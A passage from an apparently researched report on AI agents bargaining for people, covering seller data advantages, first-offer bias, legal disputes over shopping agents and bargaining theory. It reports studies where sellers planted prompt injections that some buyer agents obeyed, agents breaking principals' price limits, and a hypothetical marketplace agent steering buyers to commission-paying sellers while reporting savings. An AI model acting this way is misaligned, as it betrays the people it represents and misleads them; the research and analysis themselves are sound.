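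Using the same model on both sides could even make practice more valuable to the company, because it can rehearse against the exact model its customers use and look for arguments or phrases that make that model concede. The customers can rehearse too, but they don't know the company's instructions. The company doesn't know the customers' instructions either, but it can guess them fairly well if most people keep their agent's default settings.

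Paying for a better prompt also makes more sense for people and businesses that make many deals. If a specialist charges $5,000 for a prompt that gains an extra dollar per sale, a retailer with 10,000 sales a year gains $10,000 in the first year, twice the fee. A person selling one bicycle would lose $4,999. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and opportunity that come from unequal access to agents and from differences between the agents themselves. They see the ability to delegate complex tasks at scale as one of its new causes.

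But a company that provides agents to households can spread the same $5,000 over all its customers. Good prompts are short and easy to copy, and the company can build them into every agent it offers. Of the advantages a richer side can buy, better instructions are probably the easiest for the other side to match.

### What a seller learns from thousands of buyers

Data about the other side is harder to match. A shop that has made offers to thousands of people knows who accepted, and can use what similar customers paid to estimate what the next one will pay. A customer who buys one bicycle every ten years has no comparable record for estimating the lowest price the shop will accept.

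The shop's estimate doesn't have to be exact. If the shop knows from its data that a buyer's limit is between $85 and $95, and it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can ask for $85 and be certain of a sale. The buyer then pays at most $10 less than their limit. A better negotiator can't do much to improve the buyer's result unless the rules allow a counteroffer or the buyer can buy elsewhere.

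The best field evidence comes from an experiment by Dubé and Misra (2023), in which a machine-learning system estimated how much each customer would pay. According to the summary in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026), personalized prices raised the seller's expected profit by 19% and lowered customers' total gains by 23%, compared with charging everyone the best single price. Yet more than 60% of customers got a lower price.

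It may seem odd that most customers could pay less while customers as a whole lost out. Here is how it can happen with ten bicycle buyers and a shop that will sell for anything above $60:

| Buyers | Most each will pay | Single price | Gain for each buyer | Personalized price | Gain for each buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $72 | $80 | No sale | $72 | $0 |
| 3 | $80 | $80 | $0 | $72 | $8 |
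| 4 | $90 | $80 | $10 | $90 | $0 |

If the shop must charge everyone the same, its best price is $80. It sells seven bicycles and gains $140, and the buyers gain $40 between them. If the shop can instead use its data to identify the four buyers who will pay $90, but can't tell the other six apart, it charges the four $90 and the six $72, and sells all ten bicycles. Six of the ten buyers are offered a lower price, but the buyers' total gain falls to $24, while the shop's rises to $192.

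In this example, more people get a bicycle and the total gains rise from $180 to $216. Whether that is fair depends partly on why the four buyers pay more. They may be rich, or they may be unable to wait, like the buyer with a new job to get to.

Dubé and Misra studied prices that customers didn't negotiate through agents, so, as Xie notes, their experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides delegate their decisions to algorithms. A buyer's agent could refuse the $90, ask what other people paid, or hide details that identify the buyer as someone who will pay more. Information can also help buyers, as it did in Deng and colleagues' test where only the buyer's agent knew both sides' limits.

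Sellers also have reasons for restraint. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) in which a company showed deeper discounts to customers who had recently paid a higher price for the same item. These customers placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the company's best customers. Agents that track prices would detect such differences more often than people do, so shops could lose more goodwill through personalized pricing than they do now. This only protects customers whom the shop wants to keep, which may not include someone who buys a bicycle once a decade.

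Unequal data can also prevent a trade between two agents that follow the same rule for dividing the gains. Xie shows this with a mathematical model in which each agent applies the rule to its own estimate. Suppose both agents must split the gains equally, and both know that the seller will accept no less than $60. The seller's agent, using data on similar customers, thinks the buyer would pay $100, so it asks for $80. The buyer's agent thinks the bicycle is worth only $84 to the buyer, so it offers $72. Both agents are following the rule competently, but each believes the other is breaking it.

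The provider of the buyers' agents could reduce this gap, since it also sees many purchases. If a million customers use the same service, it can learn how low a particular shop usually goes, just as the shop learns how high its customers go. The buyers then have about as much price information as the shop, provided the service uses it for their benefit. But the shop's past deals won't reveal that it is overstocked this week, while a customer's own behavior may easily reveal that they are in a hurry.

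### Buying somewhere else to go

Money also buys alternatives, which skill and information can't replace. Suppose several sellers advertise identical bicycles, and each asking price is equally likely to fall anywhere from $60 to $100. Before any haggling, a buyer who can reach only one seller faces an average price of $80. The lowest of three asking prices averages $70, and the lowest of nine averages $64.

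Agents make it nearly free to find and contact nine sellers, which helps buyers of all incomes. But someone still has to collect the bicycle, so a buyer with a van, or with money for delivery, can use offers from towns that a poorer buyer can't reach. Even if the two buyers have identical agents and lists of sellers, the richer one can credibly threaten to buy from more of those sellers.

The difference is larger between a farmer and a supermarket chain. Suppose the chain can buy carrots from forty farms, but each farm can sell to only three chains. If everyone has the same agent, the chain's agent can bargain with all forty farms at once, while the farmer's can bargain with only three buyers. Before agents, the chain's staff might have lacked the time to play forty farms off against each other, so giving both sides the same agent could make the farmer's position worse.

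The farmer can't solve this with a better prompt, and more data would mostly confirm how few buyers there are. Forty farms selling their carrots together would have a much stronger position, because a chain that refused their price would have to find carrots elsewhere. This is the same remedy as Galbraith's union or the pool of shoppers that Gal and Elkin-Koren proposed. Agents could make such a group cheaper to organize, but the farmers' strength would come from selling together, even with a mediocre agent.

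## Does each agent serve the person it represents?

An AI agent does not reliably serve the person it represents. It may misunderstand what that person wants, give way too easily, or belong to a company that earns more when that person pays more. In a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built in 2025, some buyers' agents always accepted the first offer they received in some tests. Human brokers and lawyers have similar weaknesses, but they owe their clients a legal duty of loyalty, and it is unclear whether anyone owes that duty to the user of an AI agent.

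### Winning the wrong deal

Suppose a buyer asks an agent for a bicycle and sets a limit of $100. The buyer wants to fit a child seat but forgets to mention it, and a bicycle that can't carry one is worth only $70 to them. The agent haggles the price of a racing bicycle, which can't carry the seat, down to $75. It reports a gain of $25 because the price is that far below the limit, but the buyer has lost $5.

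Researchers rarely catch this kind of mistake in bargaining experiments because they usually give each agent an exact reservation price. Most people don't have such a number, and what they would pay often depends on details they think about only when they see a particular offer. After a short chat, the agents in Project Swap often misjudged which of two books a person would prefer. An agent can ask more questions, but each one takes some of the time the agent is supposed to save.

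Even an agent that knows its principal's limit can give too much away. Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and people tend to prefer polite answers that agree with them. In a negotiation, many of the messages the model reads come from the other side, so a habit of agreeing with whoever is writing costs the principal money.

The same habit can hurt a principal whose own plan is bad. If a seller tells the agent that $65 sounds about right for the bicycle, an agreeable agent may not mention that similar ones sell for $90.

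Several earlier results fit this explanation, including Claude Sonnet 5's attempts to accept losing prices, the worse terms that warm agents got in some of the MIT competition's deals, the concessions in Project Swap, and the agents that went over budget. But none of these experiments compared the same model with and without the training that makes it agreeable, so the cause is uncertain. o3 and Grok 4.7 also bargained hard, so chatbot training doesn't always produce a soft bargainer.

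### The first offer usually wins

Most of the experiments so far put one buyer's agent against one seller's agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates a market in which many sellers compete. Its larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own AI agent. The researchers ran one market with Mexican restaurants and another with contractors.

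Each restaurant customer wanted one to three dishes, plus one or two amenities such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search for restaurants, write to them and pay for an order. The restaurants' agents answered questions and sent priced proposals. The customer's agent didn't know at first which restaurants had everything the customer wanted, or at what price, so it had to ask.

The researchers valued a suitable order at twice the average price of its dishes and an unsuitable one at zero. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable order was worth $40 to the customer, so a customer who paid $18 for it gained $22. A customer who paid $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they had asked for lost $18.

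Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses. With an ordinary search tool, the leading commercial models still did better than a simple rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores amenities.

Customers gained less when their agents had more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result suggests. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't bring better results.

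Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is a preference for whichever proposal arrives first. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some tests. The paper reports that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the ratio was only 4.5 in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

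The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of list position. The preference therefore seems to come from how agents handle offers that arrive one after another.

These percentages show which proposal won but don't measure how much the customer lost. If three restaurants offer the same meal at the same price, the customer loses nothing by taking the first offer. When prices differ, taking the first offer can cancel the benefit of searching. In the earlier example, where sellers ask between $60 and $100, the lowest of three prices averages $70. An agent that writes to all three sellers and accepts the first reply pays $80 on average, the same as if it had written to only one.

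Sellers would notice this too, and would have more reason to invest in speed than in lower prices, because a shop that answers within a second could win more sales than a cheaper shop that takes ten. An agent's provider could prevent some of this by making the agent collect several offers before it can pay.

### Sellers who try to fool the agent

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some of the tricks were familiar from advertising, such as false credentials, invented popularity and scare stories about competitors. Others were prompt injections, planted instructions like those one agent used in the MIT competition.

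| Customer's model | Effect of advertising tricks | Effect of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little | Some, in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Cheating businesses got more payments | Often got all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Cheating businesses got more payments | Often got all the payments |
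| Qwen3-4B | Cheating businesses got more payments | Often got all the payments |

Customers using the last three models would have been easy to exploit. The last two are small models that anyone can download, which weakens the case that free models can give everyone a good agent. A free model that haggles well may still follow instructions from the seller.

An agent like Claude Sonnet 4.5 could protect its principal from invented reviews and scare stories better than the principal could alone, since these tactics do work on people. But in some tests the same model accepted the first proposal every time, so a seller who can't fool it may still win the sale honestly by answering quickly.

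All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The cheating businesses were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't learn from their results. A real seller could try many descriptions and keep the ones that worked.

### Who pays the agent?

A skilled agent that resists every trick can still serve its principal badly if its provider earns money from the other side. This is the danger with the "bowling-shoe" agents that Shahidi and colleagues described, which a marketplace lends to its customers.

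Suppose two sellers offer equally good bicycles to a buyer who would pay up to $100. One asks $78 and pays the marketplace nothing. The other asks $86 and pays the marketplace a 10% commission. If the marketplace's agent recommends the $86 bicycle and the buyer accepts, the marketplace earns $8.60 and the buyer pays $8 more than necessary.

The agent can contact the second seller first, haggle the price down from $86 to $82, and truthfully tell the buyer that it saved them $4. The buyer never hears about the $78 bicycle. Participants in Project Deal couldn't tell that a weaker model had cost them money, so this buyer probably won't notice the overpayment either.

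A marketplace could also steer agents it doesn't own. If a buyer's agent tends to accept the first proposal it receives, whoever controls the order of proposals has a lot of influence over what the agent buys.

In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, warned about this kind of steering in *Agentic AI and consumers*. It said that an agent might not be a "faithful servant", and that people could end up with products that suit them less and are more profitable for someone else, possibly at higher prices. The CMA added that people may find steering harder to notice when an agent adapts closely to each of them over a long time.

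The CMA also worries that customers may not be able to take an agent's memory with them when they switch providers. This makes it harder to give agents the information they need about what their principals want. After five years of someone's shopping, an agent's memory will probably include the child seat, but the customer would have to start again with a new agent. The more information an agent has about a customer, the more its provider can steer them before leaving becomes worthwhile.

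Competition law may limit what the largest platforms can do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI and Consumer Markets*, warns clients that a dominant platform could break UK law by favoring its own services or restricting rival agents. But these rules depend on a platform's market power, so a small provider that takes commissions from sellers could steer its customers toward those sellers without breaking the rules.

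### Can a shop refuse to deal with your agent?

Shoppers can avoid a marketplace's agent by using another company's, if the marketplace allows it. Amazon has been trying to block such agents. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a user.

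A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, canceled that order. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on how US hacking law applies to AI agents.

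The ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for using the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the hacking laws.

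Amazon also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product for shoppers. This was an argument about the assistant's loyalty, made on behalf of customers who had chosen to use another company's agent. The judges found the evidence of this harm weak and abstract.

The decision protects some agents more than others. Cooley notes that a company might still be liable if its agent were more autonomous or if its servers contacted the website directly. An agent that runs in a browser on the user's laptop therefore has better protection than one that keeps negotiating from its provider's servers after the laptop is closed. Much of the benefit that Shahidi and colleagues expect comes from agents that can keep many negotiations open for months, and websites may be able to exclude those agents more easily.

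The judges also left open whether Amazon could use its terms of service to keep agents out. On September 10 they let their ruling stand, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, and Amazon turned to contract law. Its amended complaint, filed on September 21, accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter because the ruling depended on how the assistant works.

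Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on September 20, the day before it filed that complaint. It told its users that unauthorized agents violate the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. So a shop that loses in court under hacking law can still use software to keep agents out.

Amazon has some reasonable objections. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had said that Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages. That objection is weaker from the shopper's point of view, since shoppers may want their own agent in order to avoid the seller's recommendations. Perplexity argued in court that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins,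 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

Neither side in these disputes is neutral. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so Muse could also have conflicts of interest.

Buyers pay more when some sellers refuse outside agents, even if nobody steers the buyers. If nine sellers advertise the bicycle and six of them refuse outside agents, the lowest price the buyer's agent can find averages $70 instead of $64. The buyer could check those six sites personally, but the agent was supposed to save them that work.

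### Don't human agents have the same conflicts?

Human agents can have conflicts of interest with the people they represent. An estate agent who represents a buyer for a percentage of the price earns more when the buyer pays more. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns more when a dispute lasts longer. People still hire both, and on the whole they are probably better off for it, so conflicts of interest aren't a good enough reason to reject AI agents.

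Lawyers and many brokers have a duty of loyalty to their clients. In general, someone who agrees to act for another person must put that person's interests first, follow their instructions, keep their secrets, and take no hidden payments from the other side. A client can sue over a breach, and a lawyer who commits one can lose the right to practice.

Software can't owe these duties, because it isn't a legal person. The company that provides the agent might owe them, but it can describe the agent as a tool in its terms of service and leave the user responsible for what the agent does. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a project that tests AI agents against a standard of loyalty borrowed from the law, calls this the "risk-allocation problem". It also considers whether providers could promise particular kinds of loyal behavior in their contracts.

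In the Amazon case, Perplexity benefited from the view that its assistant is a tool. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser filling in an address at checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had also described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between these comparisons, and their ruling covers only the hacking laws. But a company that successfully argues that its agent is just a tool will find it easier to argue that the agent owes the user no loyalty.

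Some legal protections already apply whatever we call the agent. In the UK, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A service that uses an agent to find deals must disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results, and any links with suppliers.

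Here is how these rules compare with a lawyer's duties:

| Duty | Lawyer acting for a client | UK business offering an AI agent to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Take responsibility for the work | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading the person it serves | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose financial links with the other side | Yes | Yes, if it would affect the consumer's decision |
| Put that person's interests first | Yes | Not under consumer law alone |

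The last row matters to the buyer of the $86 bicycle. If the marketplace promised to find the cheapest match, recommending that bicycle would be misleading. If it promised only a good bicycle and clearly disclosed its commission, it could probably recommend the more expensive one legally. A lawyer or broker with a duty of loyalty would have to do more than disclose the commission.

Consumer law also protects only some of the people who need a loyal agent. A farmer selling carrots to a supermarket is a business, so it doesn't protect the farmer from a disloyal agent. Other rules may apply in particular industries, and a lawyer who uses an AI agent still owes the client the usual duties.

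Responsibility for AI agents is spread across several UK regulators. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) cites a joint paper in which the competition, finance, data protection and communications regulators note that a single retail assistant could concern all four of them.

*Loyal Agent Evals* identifies one protection in US law that a contract can't remove. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most states have adopted, a person can sometimes undo a mistake they made when dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct it. This helps someone who orders ten bicycles instead of one, but it does little for someone whose own agent chose the seller that paid a commission.

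A duty of loyalty would be harder to enforce for AI agents in one way, because a popular agent can affect far more people than a dishonest broker can. A small change to it could cost millions of people a dollar each, too little for any of them to investigate. But software is much easier to test than a person. An auditor could give an agent the same request a thousand times, change only which seller pays a commission, and see whether the recommendations change. *Loyal Agent Evals* already tests agents in 40 scenarios where they act for a consumer and seven where they act for a business.

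AI companies also have a conflict of interest that lawyers mostly avoid. A law firm generally can't represent the buyer and the seller in the same negotiation unless both agree. An AI company with a popular model will often supply both agents without either principal knowing. It may have no reason to favor either side when two strangers haggle over a bicycle, but it does have a reason to favor a large company that pays it millions of dollars a year.

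Anthropic's models represented both sides in its own office markets. The company has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting the other side, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Colliander (2026) in *AI ska förhandla din lön*. American lawyers can't lie to the other side about important facts, but they can usually bluff about the lowest price their client would accept. An agent that followed the same rule couldn't invent a second buyer for the bicycle, but it could insist that the seller won't go below $90.

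## Why do two capable agents sometimes fail to agree?

Two capable agents can fail to agree because each hides its principal's limit and asks for slightly too much, or because each tries to look unable to concede. Better bargaining skill doesn't remove either problem. But today's agents rarely miss a good deal completely. In a 2026 study of simulated supply contracts, agents agreed 98.9% of the time but took more than twice as many rounds as theory predicts, so most of their losses came from delay.

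### When neither side knows the other's limit

Suppose each side's limit for a bicycle could be anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely, and each agent knows only its own principal's limit. Half of the time, the buyer values the bicycle more than the seller does, so a deal would benefit both. It seems that two good enough agents should find every such deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that they can't, whatever the rules of the negotiation. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

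- The two limits are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range.
- The ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be possible.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money to it.

The proof starts by replacing the negotiation with a referee. A referee who knew both agents' strategies could ask each side privately for its limit, work out how the talks would have ended, and impose that result. An agent that could gain by lying to the referee could have gained by bargaining differently in the talks. So if no referee can both get honest answers and make every worthwhile trade happen, no negotiation can make every worthwhile trade happen either.

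The difficulty is that the referee must reward traders for being honest. A buyer who would pay $100 could tell the referee $90. If every worthwhile trade happens, a $90 buyer gets the bicycle 90% of the time. A $100 buyer who claimed $90 would get it just as often and on the same terms, but would value it $10 more. The referee must therefore let an honest $100 buyer gain at least $9 more, on average, than a $90 buyer. The same reasoning applies to a $90 buyer who could claim $80, and so on down to zero. In small enough steps, these rewards add up to $50 for the $100 buyer and $16.67 for the average buyer. The average seller also needs $16.67.

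But the gains from trade average only $16.67, counting pairs with no possible deal as zero, and the referee needs twice that to keep both sides honest. Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals have to fail. A buyer has less reason to understate their limit if they could lose the bicycle by doing so.

### Two perfect players and a missed sale

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a game in which the buyer and seller each submit one sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade halfway between the two. Suppose the buyer's limit v (the most it would pay) and the seller's limit c (the least it would accept) are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

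In dollars, the buyer bids two thirds of their limit plus $8.33, and the seller asks two thirds of theirs plus $25. A seller with a $60 limit therefore asks $65. Here is how that compares with a lower and a higher price:

| Seller's ask | Chance of a sale | Average gain from a sale | Average gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 22.5% | $3.75 | $0.84 |
| $65 | 15.0% | $7.50 | $1.13 |
| $70 | 7.5% | $11.25 | $0.84 |

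Since both sides shade their prices, a sale happens only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's:

| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Ask | Bid | Price | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $100 | $65.00 | $75.00 | $70.00 | 25% |
| $0 | $40 | $25.00 | $35.00 | $30.00 | 75% |
| $60 | $90 | $65.00 | $68.33 | $66.67 | 22% |
| $60 | $80 | $65.00 | $61.67 | No sale | |

The seller and buyer in the last row lose $20 even though both are perfectly skilled. A better agent on either side would have submitted the same price. The first two rows show that equal skill doesn't guarantee an even split when limits are hidden. A buyer whose limit is near the top of the range can bid far below it, because most sellers they might meet would accept less. Buyers and sellers gain the same on average over many deals, but one seller here still got only a quarter of the gain.

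In this game, the two sides miss 44% of worthwhile trades but lose only 16% of the possible gains, because the missed trades are worth just $12 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules could do better for these limits. If both sides bargain as strategically as they can, extra rounds or more persuasive messages can't raise the gains above 84% of what is possible.

### How far does the theorem reach?

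The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that the seller's limit is at most $70 and the buyer's is at least $75, because both will always accept a fixed price of $72.

Whether two agents agree can also depend on who owns the item beforehand. Lecture notes from Ohio State University, *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading," JET 1983*, consider two people who each own half of an item. Both report what it is worth to them, and whoever reports the higher value keeps the item and pays the other a third of that value. If two flatmates share a bicycle worth $90 to one and $60 to the other, the first pays $30. A buyer wants to understate the bicycle's value and a seller wants to overstate it, but neither flatmate knows in advance which they will be, so the temptations cancel out and honesty is the best strategy. In most deals between agents, however, each side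 knows its role from the start.

Attitudes to risk can also change the result. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that a dollar is always worth the same to each side, and found cases where every worthwhile trade can happen. A later version of the paper adds that strong enough risk aversion can make this possible. Intuitively, someone afraid of losing a deal has less reason to risk it for a better price. An agent told to maximize its average gain won't have that fear, so it might lose deals that a cautious principal would have made.

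Real bargainers also lose deals for other reasons. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* reports that 17–24% of negotiating pairs at wholesale used-car auctions failed to trade when both could have gained, and that 12–23% of the possible gains were lost as a result. The theorem allows a nearly perfect result in this market, so hidden limits alone can't explain the loss.

Language models often do better than this. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, copies of o3 closed nearly all possible deals without knowing each other's limits. But they faced no penalty for waiting, and sellers' limits were at least 10% below the item's historical low price, which left plenty of room for many deals.

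The agents may also have been less strategic than the theorem assumes. An agent that shades its price less makes a deal easier to reach but gets its principal a worse price. If that explains the high deal rates, better bargainers could miss more deals. In the tournament, however, the strongest bargainer also had the highest deal rate.

### Waiting as proof

If agents can keep talking, they may reach a deal late rather than fail to reach one. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023) describe a 1992 model by Peter Cramton in which two equally patient sides with hidden limits trade whenever a deal is possible, but only after a delay.

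Delay gives each side evidence about the other's limit. A buyer who would pay up to $100 for a bicycle gains more from a deal than one who would pay up to $70, and so loses more by waiting a week for it. If a buyer's agent holds out for a week, the seller has some reason to believe that the buyer's limit is low. An agent that only claims a low limit gives no such evidence, because an agent whose buyer has a high limit could make the same claim just as easily.

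The theorem still applies to Cramton's bargainers, whose private information leads to delayed trades instead of missed ones. If waiting two months reduces the value of a deal by 20%, the two sides lose as much, on average, as they would from a 20% chance of no deal.

*Bargaining with incomplete information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2002), a survey of this research, reports that in some models agreement can be substantially delayed even when only one side has private information. It uses union contract talks as a prominent real example. Workers can find out through a strike whether a firm really can't afford a raise, but strikes are expensive.

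### Demands that neither side can take back

Agents can also reach a deadlock when they know each other's limits. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers can gain by giving up their freedom to compromise. Suppose the buyer signs a binding contract to pay a friend $50 if they pay more than $61 for the bicycle. At $62, the bicycle would cost the buyer $112, more than the $100 it is worth to them. A seller who knows this can either accept $61 or lose the sale.

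The contract works only if the buyer can't cancel it, the seller knows about it, and the seller hasn't already made a similar commitment. Schelling noted that hiring an agent can have the same effect. If the agent can't change its instructions and the other side can see this, arguing with it is pointless.

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models a negotiation in which both sides announce demands at once, before either knows how much it would lose by backing down. If both then find they would lose too much, there is no deal, even though both are rational and know exactly what they give up by not agreeing.

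In a simplified version using the bicycle, the seller's agent can try to commit to $95 and the buyer's agent to $65. If only one commitment holds, the other side gives in and gains $5. If both hold, there is no sale. If neither holds, the agents trade at $80.

| Chance that a commitment holds | How often each agent tries to commit | Failed negotiations | Average gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
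| 0% | Makes no difference | 0% | $20.00 |
| 25% | Always | 6% | $18.75 |
| 50% | Always | 25% | $15.00 |
| 100% | 75% of the time | 56% | $8.75 |

When commitments hold half the time, an agent does better by trying to commit, whatever the other one does. Against an opponent that tries, it averages $15 if it also tries and $12.50 if it doesn't. So both try, and each averages $15 instead of the $20 it would get if neither tried.

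When commitments always hold, an agent that expects the other to commit should give in and take the $5. But two copies of one model may have no way to decide which of them gives in. The last row shows what happens if each chooses at random with the same odds. They could instead follow a convention, such as the buyer always giving in. That would prevent deadlock, but one side would get seven eighths of the gains every time.

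### Pretending to be immovable

In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed that bargainers can lose gains in this way even if neither has made a commitment, as long as each thinks the other might have.

Suppose there is a small chance that the seller's agent has instructions to hold out for $90 forever, and an equally small chance that the buyer's agent will never go above $70. An agent that is willing to compromise can hide this by holding out. The longer it does so, the more likely it seems that it will never move, and the more reason the other side has to give in. But the other agent is doing the same thing, so each waits for the other to give in.

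If delay costs each principal 1% of the deal's value per day, each ordinary agent has about a 0.5% chance of giving in each day, and the standoff lasts about 100 days on average. Each side's expected gain is then $10, the same as if it had given in on the first day. The two sides almost always reach a deal, but waiting uses up half of the $40 on average.

Faster software wouldn't shorten a standoff between two agents. They could exchange a thousand offers a second, but holding out shows determination only if it hurts the principal, and the principal's losses from delay still build up over days.

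Abreu and Gul also found that the delay almost disappears when each side can choose from many possible demands and immovable bargainers are extremely rare. The split then depends on patience, as it does in Rubinstein's model.

### Does software make commitment easier?

Software makes it easier to fix a demand, as Hadfield and Koh noted, but not to prove that it is fixed. The buyer can't see the instructions of the seller's agent, and any agent can claim it can't go lower. The seller can also start again with a more flexible agent if the talks fail. To convince the buyer, the seller needs something the buyer can check, such as a public program that releases the bicycle only for a payment of $90. An online shop's checkout page already works similarly, and few customers try to haggle with it.

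A reputation can also make a commitment believable, but this helps large firms more. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it has to protect its reputation for future cases. Similarly, a retailer whose agent gives in to one customer may face thousands of others who have learned to hold out. Someone selling a single bicycle has no such reason to stay firm, so they have less power to commit, even with an identical agent.

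Some models may also fail to keep a commitment under pressure, as the agents that broke their principals' limits did. Commitments by today's agents therefore probably hold only some of the time. In the simplified bicycle example, even a 25% chance that a commitment would hold was enough to make both agents try to commit.

### Agents that agree late

The best evidence on delay comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where two language models bargain over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. For up to ten rounds, the two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. A deal that benefits both sides always exists.

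In the main experiment, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with its own copy, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The researchers told the agents how much of a deal's value each side would keep per round of delay, which ranged from 40% to 90%. Only 24 negotiations failed, all because they ran out of rounds. Here is what happened to the possible gains:

| Outcome | Share of the possible gains |
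|---|---|
| Realized, after the cost of delay | 66.2% |
| Lost to delay | 29.2% |
| Lost to poorly chosen contract terms | 2.9% |
| Lost to failed negotiations | 1.1% |
| Lost to agreements that cost one side money | 0.6% |

The total loss was 33.8%, and delay accounted for about 26 times as much of it as failed negotiations. But these delay costs were meant as a stress test. A round between two models takes seconds, and no real firm loses 10% of a contract's value in that time, let alone 60%. Losses on this scale would be more plausible if each round had to wait for a manager's approval. Without delay costs, the agents realized 95.4% of the gains.

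Theory predicts an average of 1.25 rounds, but the agents took 2.98, partly because they made poor opening offers. A seller that goes first should make an offer meant for a high-demand buyer and let a low-demand buyer reject it and counter. But the models opened with an average of about 60 units, which is too few for a high-demand buyer and too many for a low-demand one.

The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 gained by holding out longer against the weaker GPT-5 mini. As the seller, GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average, in talks that averaged 2.46 rounds. With the roles reversed, GPT-5 mini earned $680 on average, in talks that averaged 2.03 rounds.

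More capable models reached deals more often but took longer. The top model from each company always reached a deal with its own copy, in an average of 3.25 rounds, while the weakest models failed to reach one 3.2% of the time and took an average of 2.75 rounds. The top models also reached a deal in all 1,440 negotiations with one another. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the slowest of the nine models, at 3.75 rounds. Its copies realized 98.7% of the gains before the penalty for delay but only 50.8% after it, the lowest of any model.

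The more patient agents also took less advantage of their patience than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the predicted share of the gains for the buyer was about 13%, but the buyer got 40%. This may be one reason so few negotiations failed, since an agent that demands less is easier to agree with.

### Telling an agent to be patient

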